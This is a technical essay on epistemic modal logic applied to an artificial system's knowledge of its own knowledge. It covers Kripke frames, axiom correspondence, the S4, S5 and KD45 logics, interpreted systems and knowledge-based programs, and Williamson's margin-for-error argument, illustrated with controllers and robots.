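# Epistemic modal logics for an AI system's model of its own knowledge

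## Possible worlds, axioms and the properties they correspond to

Epistemic logic deals with knowledge, and doxastic logic deals with belief. Both are kinds of modal logic, the study of operators such as "necessarily" and "possibly" that attach to a whole sentence and make a new one. Here the operators are K, for "the system knows that", and Bel, for "the system believes that". If p stands for "the tank is full", Kp means "the system knows that the tank is full". Since Kp is itself a sentence, K can attach to it again to make KKp, which means "the system knows that it knows that the tank is full".

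Much of the debate in the field is about which axioms, or laws, these operators should obey. Two examples are whether a system that knows something always knows that it knows it, and whether a system that doesn't know something always knows that it doesn't. Philosophers first asked such questions about people, and computer scientists later asked them about the artificial agents they design. For an artificial system, the answers depend partly on how it is built, because its designers decide what record, if any, it keeps of its own knowledge.

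The formal study of these laws goes back to work by G.H. von Wright in 1951. Most later work rests on an idea from Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), that to know something is to have information that excludes every possibility in which it is false. Hintikka worked with partial descriptions of possible worlds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019). The models now in general use have complete worlds and a relation between them, and are named after the logician Saul Kripke.

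### Worlds and the relation between them

A possible world is a complete way things might be, including the state of the system itself. A model of the system's own knowledge must include that state because two worlds can be identical outside the system and differ only in the contents of its memory. The accessibility relation, R, links each world w to every world v that the system has not ruled out in w. Logicians write "v is accessible from w" as wRv and draw it as an arrow from w to v.

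The operator K then gets a simple truth condition:

- Kp is true at a world w if and only if p is true at every world accessible from w.

K has a partner, its dual, which is short for ¬K¬ ("the system does not know that not"). Written ⟨K⟩, it has this condition:

- ⟨K⟩p is true at w if and only if p is true at some world accessible from w.

The natural reading of ⟨K⟩p is "for all the system knows, p". Kp is true when p holds in all accessible worlds, and ⟨K⟩p is true when p holds in at least one. Belief works the same way, with its own accessibility relation.

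Suppose a controller runs a pump to fill a tank. A gauge sends the message "full" only when the tank is full, but the message sometimes gets lost. There are three possible worlds. In w1 the tank is full and the message has arrived. In w2 the tank is full and no message has arrived. In w3 the tank is not full and no message has arrived. The controller keeps a list of the worlds it has not ruled out, which starts with all three. When a message arrives, a routine only removes every world in which the tank is not full. It does not record that the message arrived, so w2 stays on the list.

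With p for "the tank is full" and m for "a message has arrived", the model looks like this:

```
     ┌───────────────────────────────────┐
     ▼                                   │
┌─────────┐       ┌─────────┐       ┌─────────┐
│   w1    │ <---> │   w2    │ <---> │   w3    │
│  p, m   │       │  p, ¬m  │       │ ¬p, ¬m  │
└─────────┘       └─────────┘       └─────────┘
```

Each world also has an arrow to itself, which the drawing omits. Of the nine arrows that three worlds allow, only one is missing, the arrow from w1 to w3. Some formulas and their values:

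- Kp is true at w1. The accessible worlds are w1 and w2, and the tank is full in both.
- Kp is false at w2, because w3 is accessible from there. The tank is in fact full at w2, but the controller has nothing that excludes the alternative.
- ⟨K⟩¬m is true at w1. A message has arrived, and yet for all the controller knows none has.
- KKp is false at w1. It would be true only if Kp were true at both w1 and w2, and Kp is false at w2. So at w1 the controller knows that the tank is full and does not know that it knows.
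- K¬Kp is false at w2. It would be true only if ¬Kp were true at all three worlds, and at w1 it isn't. So at w2 the controller lacks a piece of knowledge and does not know that it lacks it.

Nested formulas need no new rule. We evaluate the inner formula at every world, then apply the condition for the outer operator.

In a contrasting example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Zoe can hear a hen clucking in a yard she can't see, where there may also be a silent dog. She cannot distinguish the hen-and-dog world from the hen-only world, in either direction, but she can distinguish both from the worlds without a hen. With these arrows, she knows that there is a hen, knows that she knows it, and knows that she does not know whether there is a dog. Her higher-order knowledge is perfect while the controller's is poor only because the arrows connect the worlds differently in the two cases.

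### Frames, and the table of axioms

To connect axioms with patterns of arrows, we set aside the particular facts of a model. A frame is a set of worlds with an accessibility relation but no assignment of facts to the worlds. A formula is valid on a frame if it is true at every world under every assignment of facts. An axiom such as Kp → p is a schema in which p stands for any formula, and it is valid on a frame when all its instances are.

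Correspondence has to be defined on frames because a single model can satisfy an axiom without having the property the axiom corresponds to. Antonelli (2014), in *Classical Correspondence Theory for Basic Modal Logic*, gives an example with two worlds, u and v, each accessible from the other but not from itself. The same basic facts hold at both worlds, so every formula has the same truth value at u as at v. If Kp is true at u, then p is true at v and therefore at u. The same reasoning applies at v, so the axiom Kp → p holds throughout the model even though neither world is accessible from itself. But if the accessibility relation stays the same and p is true only at v, then Kp is true and p is false at u, so the axiom is not valid on the frame.

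The table lists the commonly used axioms. Its last column gives each property as a first-order formula, which here means one that mentions only worlds and arrows. The variables x, y and z range over worlds.

| Axiom | Formula | Plain reading | Property of the relation | First-order formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq) | If the system knows that p implies q, and knows p, it knows q | None: valid on every frame | – |
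| Consistency (D) | Bel p → ¬Bel ¬p | The system does not believe both a claim and its negation | Serial | ∀x ∃y xRy |
| Factivity (T) | Kp → p | What the system knows is true | Reflexive | ∀x xRx |
| Positive introspection (4) | Kp → KKp | If the system knows something, it knows that it knows it | Transitive | ∀x ∀y ∀z ((xRy ∧ yRz) → xRz) |
| Negative introspection (5) | ¬Kp → K¬Kp | If the system does not know something, it knows that it does not | Euclidean | ∀x ∀y ∀z ((xRy ∧ xRz) → yRz) |
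| Symmetry axiom | p → K⟨K⟩p | If something is true, the system knows that it has not ruled it out | Symmetric | ∀x ∀y (xRy → yRx) |

Every row holds for either operator. D is written with Bel only because it is mainly used for belief. The letters and numbers are historical labels with no descriptive meaning.

The distribution axiom holds for every accessibility relation, whereas the other five axioms are optional. If "p implies q" and p are both true at every accessible world, so is q. Necessitation, the rule that every theorem of the logic is known, also holds for every relation, because a theorem is true at all worlds and hence at all accessible ones. Anyone who models knowledge with accessible worlds must therefore accept both, and with them logical omniscience, the consequence that a system knows everything that follows from what it knows.

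Seriality rules out worlds with no outgoing arrow. At such a world, Bel p is true for every p, including contradictions, because there is no accessible world where p could be false. Antonelli notes that this makes D a special case, since any single model in which every instance of D is true must be serial, with no need to vary the facts at its worlds.

A frame is Euclidean if any two worlds accessible from a third are accessible from each other. The two may be the same world, so every world that is accessible from anywhere is accessible from itself. When accessibility represents belief, this means that at every world the system has not ruled out, the beliefs it holds there are true. The system therefore believes, for any p, that if it believes p, then p is true (Bel(Bel p → p)). It may still be wrong about the actual world, which need not be accessible from itself.

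### Why positive introspection goes with transitivity

Axiom 4 is valid on a frame if and only if the frame is transitive. The proof takes one argument in each direction.

Suppose first that the frame is transitive. Under any assignment of facts, let w be a world where Kp is true. Take any world v accessible from w, and any world u accessible from v. By transitivity, u is also accessible from w, so p is true at u. Since this holds for every u accessible from v, Kp is true at v. Since that holds for every v accessible from w, KKp is true at w.

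For the other direction, suppose that the frame is not transitive. Then somewhere in it there are worlds w, v and u with an arrow from w to v and one from v to u, but none from w to u. The task is to find facts that make the axiom fail. Let p be true at exactly the worlds accessible from w and false everywhere else. Then:

1. Kp is true at w, by the choice of p.
2. p is false at u, because u is not accessible from w.
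3. Kp is false at v, because u is accessible from v.
4. KKp is false at w, because v is accessible from w.

Kp → KKp is therefore false at w. Every non-transitive frame has a counterexample of this kind, so axiom 4 is valid only on transitive frames.

The pump controller is an example. Arrows run from w1 to w2 and from w2 to w3, but not from w1 to w3. The worlds accessible from w1 are w1 and w2, which are the only worlds where the tank is full.

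The same method shows that axiom 5 corresponds to the Euclidean property. On a Euclidean frame, suppose that Kp is false at w, so that p is false at some accessible world v. Take any world u accessible from w. By the Euclidean property, v is accessible from u, so Kp is false at u too. Since this holds for every such u, K¬Kp is true at w. If the frame is not Euclidean, there are worlds u and v, both accessible from some w, such that v is not accessible from u. Let p be false at v and true everywhere else. Then Kp is false at w because of v, but true at u. The system at w has therefore not ruled out a world in which it knows p, so K¬Kp is false at w. In the tank example, w is w2, u is w1 and v is w3.

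The missing arrow also breaks the symmetry axiom, because w1 is accessible from w3 but w3 is not accessible from w1. At w3 the tank is not full, but the controller has not ruled out w1, where it knows the tank is full. Only factivity and consistency still hold, since every world is accessible from itself.

Each of these proofs depends on a clever choice of facts, but in 1975 Henrik Sahlqvist showed that for a large class of axioms a mechanical procedure can compute the matching first-order property. His theorem covers implications whose second half is positive, meaning that no p in it stands under a negation, and whose first half is built with "and", "or" and ⟨K⟩ from basic sentences, each possibly preceded by a string of K's. All the optional axioms in the table have this shape or an equivalent form that does. The procedure finds the smallest set of worlds at which p must be true for the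 first half of the axiom to be true, and substitutes a description of that set for p. For 4, it is the set of worlds accessible from w. The theorem also shows that Sahlqvist axioms are strong enough to derive everything that is valid on their frames, which correspondence alone does not guarantee. Someone who proposes a new principle about a system's self-knowledge can therefore often compute what it requires of the relation and rely on the resulting logic to be complete. Löb's axiom, K(Kp → p) → Kp, falls outside Sahlqvist's class, and its frame property (transitivity together with the absence of endless chains of arrows) has no first-order formulation. No algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary modal formula, whether it has a first-order counterpart.

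### How the properties combine

Axioms that look independent can force one another, and the relational side is usually the quickest place to see it.

Factivity and negative introspection correspond to a relation that is reflexive and Euclidean. Such a relation is also symmetric, because if wRv, then reflexivity gives wRw, and the Euclidean property gives vRw. It is transitive too, because if wRv and vRu, then symmetry gives vRw, and the Euclidean property gives wRu. The relation is therefore an equivalence relation, which divides the worlds into separate groups, with arrows between all the members of a group and none between groups. A designer who wants a system to know only truths, and to know that it doesn't know something whenever it doesn't, therefore also gets positive introspection and the symmetry axiom, even if the specification didn't include them.

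The second combination concerns belief. Suppose that the relation for Bel is serial, transitive and symmetric. From any world w there is an arrow to some v, by seriality. Symmetry gives an arrow back from v to w, and transitivity joins the two into an arrow from w to itself. The relation is reflexive, so everything the system believes is true. Course slides from the National Technical University of Athens' *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2021) derive the same result from the axioms alone:

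1. Bel p → Bel Bel p (positive introspection)
2. Bel Bel p → ¬Bel ¬Bel p (consistency)
3. ¬Bel ¬Bel p → p (the symmetry axiom, in an equivalent form)
4. Bel p → p (from 1, 2 and 3)

If a system's beliefs are consistent and positively introspective, and they obey the symmetry axiom, then they can never be false. None of these three assumptions states that beliefs must be true, and each can seem like a modest requirement for orderly belief. A model of a system that can be mistaken must therefore drop at least one of them.

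Seriality, symmetry and transitivity are all needed to derive reflexivity. An exercise in the chapter *Accessibility* of the textbook *Logic 2: Modal Logic* presents a student's mistaken argument that symmetry and transitivity suffice. The student reasons that if an arrow leads from one world to another, symmetry gives an arrow back, and transitivity then gives an arrow from the first world to itself. This assumes that every world has an arrow leading out of it, which is what seriality guarantees. A world with no arrows trivially satisfies symmetry and transitivity but is not accessible from itself.

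Consistency and both introspection axioms, by contrast, allow false beliefs. Suppose there are two worlds, u and v, and only two arrows, one from u to v and one from v to itself. The relation is serial, transitive and Euclidean. If p is true at v and false at u, the system at u wrongly believes p, and it also believes that it believes p. No arrow leads to u, so the relation is not symmetric and the system at u has excluded the world it is in.

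### The standard logics

Some sets of axioms are used so often that they have names. All include the distribution axiom and the necessitation rule. The first three are logics of knowledge and the last is a logic of belief.

- S4 adds factivity and positive introspection. The relation is reflexive and transitive.
- S4.2 adds to S4 the axiom ⟨K⟩Kp → K⟨K⟩p: if, for all the system knows, it knows p, then it knows that it has not ruled p out. The relation is also convergent, so that any two worlds accessible from a third have some accessible world in common: ∀x ∀y ∀z ((xRy ∧ xRz) → ∃t (yRt ∧ zRt)).
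- S5 adds factivity and negative introspection to the basic rules. By the first combination result above, the relation is an equivalence relation.
- KD45 has consistency, positive introspection and negative introspection. The relation is serial, transitive and Euclidean. The K in the name refers to the basic logic that all four share and has nothing to do with the knowledge operator.

Among the three logics of knowledge, every theorem of S4 is also a theorem of S4.2, and every theorem of S4.2 is also a theorem of S5. Hintikka accepted positive introspection for knowledge and rejected negative introspection, so S4 is the nearest match to his view, although his formal system differs enough to make the comparison inexact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wolfgang Lenzen proposed S4.2 in 1978, while Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, whose 1995 book brought epistemic logic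 and computer science together, use S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief.

The link between knowledge and belief gives a reason to single out S4.2 from its neighbours. Another chapter of the same textbook, *Epistemic Logic*, derives the extra axiom by assuming that belief is consistent and that three principles connect it to knowledge: the system believes whatever it knows (Kp → Bel p); if it doesn't believe something, it knows that it doesn't (¬Bel p → K¬Bel p); and whatever it believes, it believes that it knows (Bel p → Bel Kp). The last principle fits belief in the strong sense of having no doubt.

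If the system believes p, then it believes that it knows p. By consistency, it does not believe that it doesn't know p, and since it believes everything it knows, it does not *know* that it doesn't know p either, so ⟨K⟩Kp is true. If the system does not believe p, then it knows that it does not believe p. Since not believing p implies not knowing p, it also knows that it does not know p, so ⟨K⟩Kp is false. Under these assumptions, the system believes p exactly when, for all it knows, it knows p. Substituting ⟨K⟩Kp for Bel p in the consistency axiom gives exactly ⟨K⟩Kp → K⟨K⟩p.

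If we add negative introspection for knowledge, which is equivalent to ⟨K⟩Kp → Kp, the same derivation leads from "the system believes p" to "the system knows p". Belief and knowledge become equivalent, so no belief is ever false. Kraus and Lehmann stated this result in 1986. It follows from four assumptions: negative introspection for knowledge, consistency for belief, and the two linking principles that the system believes what it knows and believes that it knows what it believes. Van der Hoek showed in 1993 that no three of them are enough. The popular pairing of S5 for knowledge with KD45 for belief already contains the first two, so a designer who adopts it cannot also have both linking principles in full generality without making belief and knowledge equivalent.

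### Knowledge that a designer ascribes and knowledge that a system represents

The formalism doesn't specify where the accessibility relation comes from. In an artificial system, it can come from two quite different sources, and the same system can satisfy an axiom under one and violate it under the other.

One source of the arrows between worlds is the designer's description of the system from outside. The designer draws an arrow between two worlds whenever the machine's internal state is the same in both. This is a version of what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the indistinguishability interpretation, which is common in theoretical computer science and economics and goes back at least to Daniel Lehmann's 1984 work. On this interpretation, the system knows p if p is true whenever the system is in its current state. The machine needs no vocabulary for p and no component that deals with knowledge.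 A thermostat whose metal strip bends only above twenty degrees "knows", in this sense, that the room is warmer than twenty degrees when the strip is bent. *Epistemic Logic* makes a similar point about people when it suggests that K formalises implicit knowledge, the information someone has whether or not they realise what follows from it.

The other source is a structure inside the system, such as a list of open possibilities, a store of sentences or a confidence score. Here the arrows lead to the worlds that this structure leaves open. The structure counts as the system's own representation only if the system holds it and the system's later behaviour depends on what it contains. A log file that no routine ever reads meets only the first condition.

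Represented knowledge and knowledge ascribed by internal state differ in the pump controller example. The arrows in the drawing came from the controller's list, so they describe represented knowledge. A designer who ascribes knowledge by internal state would draw no arrow between w1 and w2. The list has two entries at w1 and three at w2, so the controller's memory differs between them. Worlds w2 and w3 have the same memory contents and stay linked. The relation is now an equivalence relation, with w1 in a group by itself, and S5 holds throughout. At w1 the controller knows that the tank is full, knows that it knows this, and even knows that a message has arrived. At w2 it knows that it doesn't know that the tank is full.

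Both drawings are accurate. The ascribed relation describes what information the controller's state carries, which may be all an engineer needs to prove that the pump never runs over. But suppose that the controller should request a second reading whenever it does not know whether the tank is full. The routine that does this has to consult something in the controller, and it cannot use the designer's diagram. If it uses the list to work out whether the controller knows, it cannot settle the question at w1, because w2 is still listed. Introspection in the ascribed sense follows from the definition, but in the represented sense it requires extra machinery, such as a record that the message arrived.

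Ascribed knowledge and a system's representation of its own knowledge also call for different evidence. Ascribed knowledge follows from a description of the system's states and the worlds in which they occur, so its axioms can be proved. Checking whether a system represents its own knowledge correctly requires inspecting the mechanism, which may be faulty, or testing what the system does. A representation can also exclude possibilities that the system's state does not rule out. If a start-up routine removes w3 from the list before any message has arrived, the controller believes that the tank is full but has no information to support that belief, which is false in w3.

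## A processor whose knowledge is fixed by its memory

Computer scientists worked out a precise theory of ascribed knowledge in the 1980s to reason about networks of processors that exchange messages. Halpern and Moses presented the first version of their paper *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* in 1984. The textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge*, by Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), gives a full account.

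The theory assigns each processor a local state containing all the information it can access. For a simple device, this is the content of its memory. Whatever else matters to the analysis, such as the temperature of a room or a message in transit, belongs to the environment. A global state lists the state of the environment and the local state of every processor, so with n processors it has the form (e, s₁, …, sₙ). A run describes one complete history by assigning a global state to each of the times 0, 1, 2 and so on. A system, in the technical sense, is a set of runs. An interpreted system is a system together with an assignment of basic facts to the global states.

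The possible worlds are the points of the system, where a point is a run together with a time. Two points are indistinguishable to a processor, and so accessible from each other, if its local state is the same in both.

The designer decides which runs to include and how much detail to put into the local states, and these choices affect what the processor knows. Fagin and colleagues call the process "far more of an art than a science".

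### Why S5 holds for every processor

Write s(w) for the processor's local state at world w. The accessibility relation is then: wRv if and only if s(w) = s(v). It inherits three properties from the equals sign:

- It is reflexive, because s(w) = s(w).
- It is symmetric, because if s(w) = s(v), then s(v) = s(w).
- It is transitive, because if s(w) = s(v) and s(v) = s(u), then s(w) = s(u).

So the accessibility relation is an equivalence relation, and factivity, positive introspection and negative introspection all hold. The proof doesn't depend on what the processor computes, or on whether it computes anything.

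Negative introspection holds because whether the processor knows p depends only on its local state. If it does not know p at one world, it does not know p at any world with the same local state, and these are the only worlds accessible from the first. In the tutorial *Epistemic Logic and its Applications*, Davis and Morgenstern check each S5 axiom this way for a device as simple as a mercury thermometer.

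A brick is an even simpler device, if we give it a single local state that never changes. Every world is then accessible from every other, so the brick "knows" only what is true in every world. For every other claim, it "knows" that it does not know it. The brick therefore satisfies negative introspection perfectly, so satisfying the axiom isn't evidence that a machine can examine itself. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) remark in *What Can Machines Know?* that philosophers dispute negative introspection for human knowledge, but that it is uncontroversial for this external notion of knowledge.

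### A controller with one bit of memory

Suppose that the temperature of a room can be 16, 18, 20, 22 or 24 degrees. A controller stores one bit, which is 1 if the temperature is above 20 and 0 otherwise. There are five worlds, in two groups:

| Stored bit | Temperatures in the group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16, 18, 20 |
| 1 | 22, 24 |

Every world in a group is accessible from every other world in it, and no arrow runs between the groups. If the temperature is 22, the bit is 1 and the following hold:

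- The controller knows that the temperature is above 20, and that it is not 18, because both claims are true at 22 and at 24.
- It does not know that the temperature is 22, because 24 is accessible.
- It knows that it does not know this. At 22 and at 24 alike, there is an accessible world where the temperature is 24.

A claim about the temperature corresponds to the set of temperatures that make it true, so the five possible temperatures give 2⁵ = 32 claims, including the trivial one and the contradictory one. When the bit is 1, the controller knows the 8 claims that are true at both 22 and 24. It does not know any of the other 24, and for each of those it "knows" that it does not know it. Yet no part of the controller lists or checks these claims. It stores only one bit, which has the same value at 22 and 24.

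Logical omniscience arises in the same way. Davis and Morgenstern point out that their thermometer knows that four colours are enough for any planar map, since this is true whenever the mercury is at its present level. Seel (1991), in *The Logical Omniscience of Reactive Systems*, argues that omniscience seems to be a problem because people read the formal properties of the logic as claims about how an agent performs, assuming that the agent manipulates formulas and that its reasoning mirrors inference in the logic. A controller that just reacts to its input derives nothing, so saying that it knows a theorem is harmless and means only that the theorem is true in every world compatible with the bit.

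### When the controller remembers past readings

Now suppose that the temperature changes by at most 2 degrees between readings, and that the controller stores the previous bit as well as the current one. The possibilities for the current temperature are:

| Previous bit | Current bit | Current temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16, 18 or 20 |
| 0 | 1 | 22 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 22 or 24 |

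When the bit has just changed from 0 to 1, the temperature must have risen from 20 to 22, so the controller knows that the temperature is 22. The one-bit controller, in the same room at the same moment, knows that it does not know this. The extra memory splits the groups of worlds that the controller cannot tell apart into smaller ones. Both controllers satisfy S5, because two worlds are still accessible from each other exactly when the controller's local state is the same in both.

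A controller that keeps every bit knows even more. If its record is 1, 0, 0, the temperature was 20 at the second reading, so it is now 18 or 20, whereas the two-bit controller can't rule out 16. A processor that retains its whole history has what Fagin and colleagues call perfect recall. By their definition, any two points with the same local state must also have the same sequence of earlier local states, ignoring immediate repetitions. After n readings there are 2ⁿ possible records, more than a million for 20 readings, so a machine with a fixed amount of memory can't retain its whole history for ever.

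A controller with perfect recall can still lose knowledge. If it knows that the temperature is 22 *now*, it may not know the temperature one reading later, because the temperature may have changed. It can also lose knowledge of its own ignorance. If the record is 0, 0, the controller doesn't know whether the temperature at the second reading was 20, and it knows that it doesn't know. If the next bit is 1, it is no longer ignorant, because only a rise from 20 could have produced that bit. According to Fagin and colleagues, the controller does keep its knowledge of any claim that stays true once it is true.

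When there are several processors, memory also affects whether S5 fully describes what they know. The 1986 paper by Fagin and colleagues gives an example with two robots, Alice and Bob. Alice does not know whether it is raining in San Francisco, but she knows that if it is, Bob knows it, and that if it isn't, Bob does not know that it isn't. S5 allows this combination. Suppose that it isn't raining. Bob could then truthfully tell Alice that he doesn't know that it is raining, and she would work out that it isn't. Two robots can't find out whether it is raining just by talking if neither had any information about it, so Alice's state of knowledge is impossible.

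This argument assumes that the robots never forget, that their knowledge starts from independent observations, and that the weather doesn't interfere with their messages. If Bob can forget, he may once have known that it was dry, passed on part of this information and then lost it, which makes Alice's state possible. The axioms of S5 are true of every collection of processors, but Fagin and colleagues prove that under all three assumptions knowledge also obeys an additional axiom. If any one of these assumptions is dropped, S5 is complete.

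### Circuits that store no sentences

In *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, Rosenschein (1985) contrasted two views of what it means for a machine to know a fact. The prevailing view was that the machine must store a sentence expressing the fact, or be able to derive one from those it stores. His alternative, the situated-automata approach, defines knowledge by the correlation between the machine's state and the state of its environment, as the theory of interpreted systems does.

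Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) applied this idea to circuits in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*. They treat the components of a circuit as separate agents and follow the flow of information between them, starting with gates and delays. A small circuit for the two-bit controller shows how such an analysis works:

```
current bit ──┬───────────────────────►┌─────┐
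              │                        │ AND │───► output
              └───► delay ───► NOT ───►└─────┘
```

The delay holds its input for one reading, the NOT gate inverts it, and the AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. From the second reading onwards, the designer can reason as follows:

1. If the upper wire carries 1, the temperature is above 20.
2. If the wire from the NOT gate carries 1, the previous bit was 0. The temperature was then at most 20, so it is now at most 22.
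3. If the output is 1, both of these hold, and the temperature is 22.

Neither input wire carries enough information to determine the temperature, but when the output wire carries 1, the temperature must be 22. In the technical sense, the output wire then knows that the temperature is 22. The circuit contains no sentence about temperature and no rule of inference, and the designer did all of the inference in a proof.

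Rosenschein and Kaelbling also introduced Rex, a language for building machines whose informational properties the designer can prove. As Davis and Morgenstern describe the method, a program takes a description of what a robot learns from its sensors and how it should respond, and produces a circuit diagram. This suits machines that must react quickly, because they don't have to search stored sentences or derive new ones.

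### Programs that test for knowledge

A natural objection is that this knowledge belongs to the designer's description, and that the machine has no model of what it knows. The theory's proponents agree with most of this. Fagin and colleagues say in the 1986 paper that a process cannot use such knowledge to answer questions, and that the notion is meant for the system designer. They repeat in their textbook that they do not assume agents compute their knowledge in any way.

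One reply is that knowledge in this sense can still determine what a machine does. A knowledge-based program contains explicit tests for knowledge, such as "if you know p, do this; otherwise do that". In an example from Fagin and colleagues' textbook, a sender has to transmit one bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver over a line that sometimes loses messages. If the sender stops before it knows that the receiver knows the bit, the receiver may never get it. The sender's program can therefore be written as "keep sending the bit until you know that the receiver knows it".

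No processor can execute this rule directly, because K quantifies over all the points of the system and the processor has only its local state. The programmer has to replace the test with one the processor can carry out, and prove that the two agree. Here the receiver sends acknowledgements once it has the bit, and the replacement test is whether the sender has received one. If it has, the receiver has the bit at every point where the sender has that local state. If it has not, the sender cannot distinguish the current point from one where every message so far was lost and the receiver lacks the bit. So the two tests agree at every point. The receiver never knows that its acknowledgement got through, so it keeps sending acknowledgements forever.

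The replacements are even simpler for the temperature controllers. "Do I know that the temperature is above 20?" becomes "is the bit 1?". With two bits, "do I know that the temperature is 22?" becomes "was the previous bit 0, and is the current bit 1?". With one bit, the controller never knows that the temperature is 22, so the programmer can replace that test with the constant "no", and the negative introspection test "do I know that I don't know that it is 22?" with the constant "yes".

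Finding the right replacement can be harder than these cases suggest, because what a processor knows depends on which runs are possible, and that depends on the program. Suppose the rule is "if you know that the lamp will never be on, switch it on", and nothing else can switch the lamp on. If the processor ever acts on the rule, the lamp comes on, so the processor did not know that the lamp would never be on. If it never acts, the lamp stays off in every run, so the processor does know this and should have acted. Therefore no set of runs fits the program. If the rule is instead "if you know that the lamp will be on at some time, switch it on", two sets of runs fit, one where the processor switches the lamp on at the start and one where it never does. *Knowledge-Based Programs*, by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, gives a condition that guarantees exactly one set of runs fits and that covers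 many of the programs in the literature.

The result of a knowledge test can also change when the machine stays the same. Suppose the one-bit controller should open a vent whenever the temperature is above 20, and the programmer writes "open the vent unless you know that the temperature is at most 22". With five possible temperatures, this works. If the bit is 1, 24 is still possible, so the vent opens, and if the bit is 0, it stays shut. But if the room never reaches 24, the controller knows that the temperature is 22 when the bit is 1, and the vent stays shut when it should open. The program fails because there are fewer possible temperatures. Sanders pointed out this lack of monotonicity, which ordinary programs don't share, and Halpern (2000) discusses it in *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications*.

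The reply to the objection therefore only partly succeeds. The finished sender acts on a stored record that exactly matches its knowledge, which is more than keeping a log that no routine reads. But the programmer established that match by proving a theorem about the whole set of runs, and the sender does not store the theorem. If a fault missing from the designer's model sets the one-bit controller's bit to 1 in a cold room, the controller's program runs as before, even though the bit no longer carries the information the proof relied on. In richer systems, the replacement test may also be impractical to compute.

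A designer can instead store a model of the possible worlds in the machine. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (Alshammari and Bennis, 2026) proposes agents for wireless networks that each store a Kripke-style model of their environment. An agent predicts its next observation and compares the prediction with its sensor readings. If the two differ by more than a set threshold often enough within a recent period, the agent registers a contradiction and revises the model. The accessibility relation is then data that the agent's own routines read and change. False messages or faulty sensors can make the stored relation exclude the actual world, so even factivity no longer follows from the definition of knowledge.

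## A robot with an imprecise position sensor

The controllers in the previous section satisfy positive introspection because sameness of local state is transitive. Imprecise measurement seems to work differently. Suppose a robot moves along a track with whole-number positions and can never rule out the positions one step from its own. At 11, it could be at 10 or 12 for all it knows, but it knows that it is not at 13.

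If we take the positions themselves as the worlds, then wRv if and only if w and v are at most one step apart. This relation is reflexive and symmetric. It isn't transitive, because 10 is accessible from 11, and 9 from 10, but 9 is not accessible from 11.

Let p be "the position is at least 10". The robot knows p wherever p is true both at its own position and at the positions on either side. To find where it knows that it knows p, we apply the same rule to Kp, and so on:

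| Position | p | Kp | KKp | KKKp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | false | false | false | false |
| 10 | true | false | false | false |
| 11 | true | true | false | false |
| 12 | true | true | true | false |
| 13 | true | true | true | true |

At 11 the robot knows that its position is at least 10, but it does not know that it knows this, because it cannot rule out being at 10, where it would not know it. At 12 it knows that it knows, which is two levels of knowledge, but it does not have a third. In general, k levels require a position of at least 10 + k, so if the track starts at 0, the robot never has every level. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* mentions the idea that each further level requires a better epistemic position, which in this model means being one step further along the track.

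Negative introspection also fails. At position 10 the robot does not know p, but it cannot rule out being at position 11, where it would know p, so it does not know that it does not know p. Of the five optional axioms, only consistency, factivity and the symmetry axiom hold.

### The argument from margins for error

The philosopher Timothy Williamson has used models of this kind since 1992 to argue against positive introspection, which philosophers call the KK principle. He relies on a safety condition, under which someone knows p only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. The textbook chapter *Epistemic Logic* motivates the condition with the example of a person who looks at the only real barn in a valley full of fake ones. The person's belief that it's a barn is true and seems justified, but they could easily have been looking at a fake, so the belief doesn't seem to be knowledge.

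If the robot could easily have been one step away, safety suggests a margin for error, meaning that the robot knows p only if p is also true one step to either side. The model above adds the converse, that the robot knows p whenever p is true throughout the margin. The argument against positive introspection doesn't need the converse, but it does need the robot to know the limits of its own knowledge. For every n, the robot must know "if I am at n, I do not know that I am not at n − 1".

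Suppose that the robot is at 12 and knows that it is not at 0. Then:

1. By positive introspection, it knows that it knows that it is not at 0.
2. It knows that if it is at 1, it does not know that it is not at 0.
3. By the distribution axiom, it therefore knows that it is not at 1.

The same reasoning leads from "not at 1" to "not at 2", and after twelve rounds it implies that the robot knows it is not at 12. But the robot is at 12, and knowledge is factive, so at least one assumption must be false. Williamson rejects positive introspection. In the model, the first ten rounds succeed and the eleventh fails. At 12 the robot knows that it is not at 10, but it does not know that it knows this, because it cannot rule out being at 11, where it would not know that it is not at 10.

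One could reject the distribution axiom instead, since no real reasoner draws every consequence of what it knows. In *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, Williamson replies that if even an idealised reasoner violates positive introspection, actual reasoners are unlikely to do better.

### A clock without marks

Positive introspection might fail here only because the model is so simple, and adding more detail to the worlds might restore it. Williamson tries to rule this out by proving that positive introspection also fails in a wide class of richer models.

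His example is an observer who looks from a distance at a round clock face with one hand and no marks. A world can include anything besides the position of the hand, such as how good the observer's eyesight is. The accessibility relation need not be symmetric. In outline, Williamson requires the following:

- If we turn the hand of any world through some angle, along with everything that depends on its position, the result is another world of the frame, and turning all the worlds in this way leaves the accessibility relation unchanged.
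- If the observer cannot exclude a turned version of their world, they cannot exclude a version turned by a smaller angle.
- In at least one realistic world, the observer can exclude some position of the hand, but there is also some turn too small for them to detect.

Let z be such a realistic world, and choose a position that the observer in z can exclude. Choose also a turn too small to detect that carries the hand to the excluded position after a whole number of repetitions. Turning z once gives a world accessible from z. By the symmetry of the frame, turning that world again gives a world accessible from it, and so on around the dial. If accessibility were transitive, the last world in this chain would be accessible from z. But its hand is at the excluded position, so accessibility is not transitive.

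Williamson also shows that these requirements add no unwanted axioms. If a formula fails on some reflexive frame, it also fails on one that meets all the requirements. He proves this by pairing each world of the original frame with each position of the hand.

The argument requires that some turns of the hand be too small to detect. A turn changes both the hand's position and how it looks to the observer, so this requirement implies that the observer cannot detect a small enough change in their own visual impression. That may be reasonable for a person, but a robot's "impression" can be a number in memory, which the robot may be able to read exactly.

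### Worlds that include the reading

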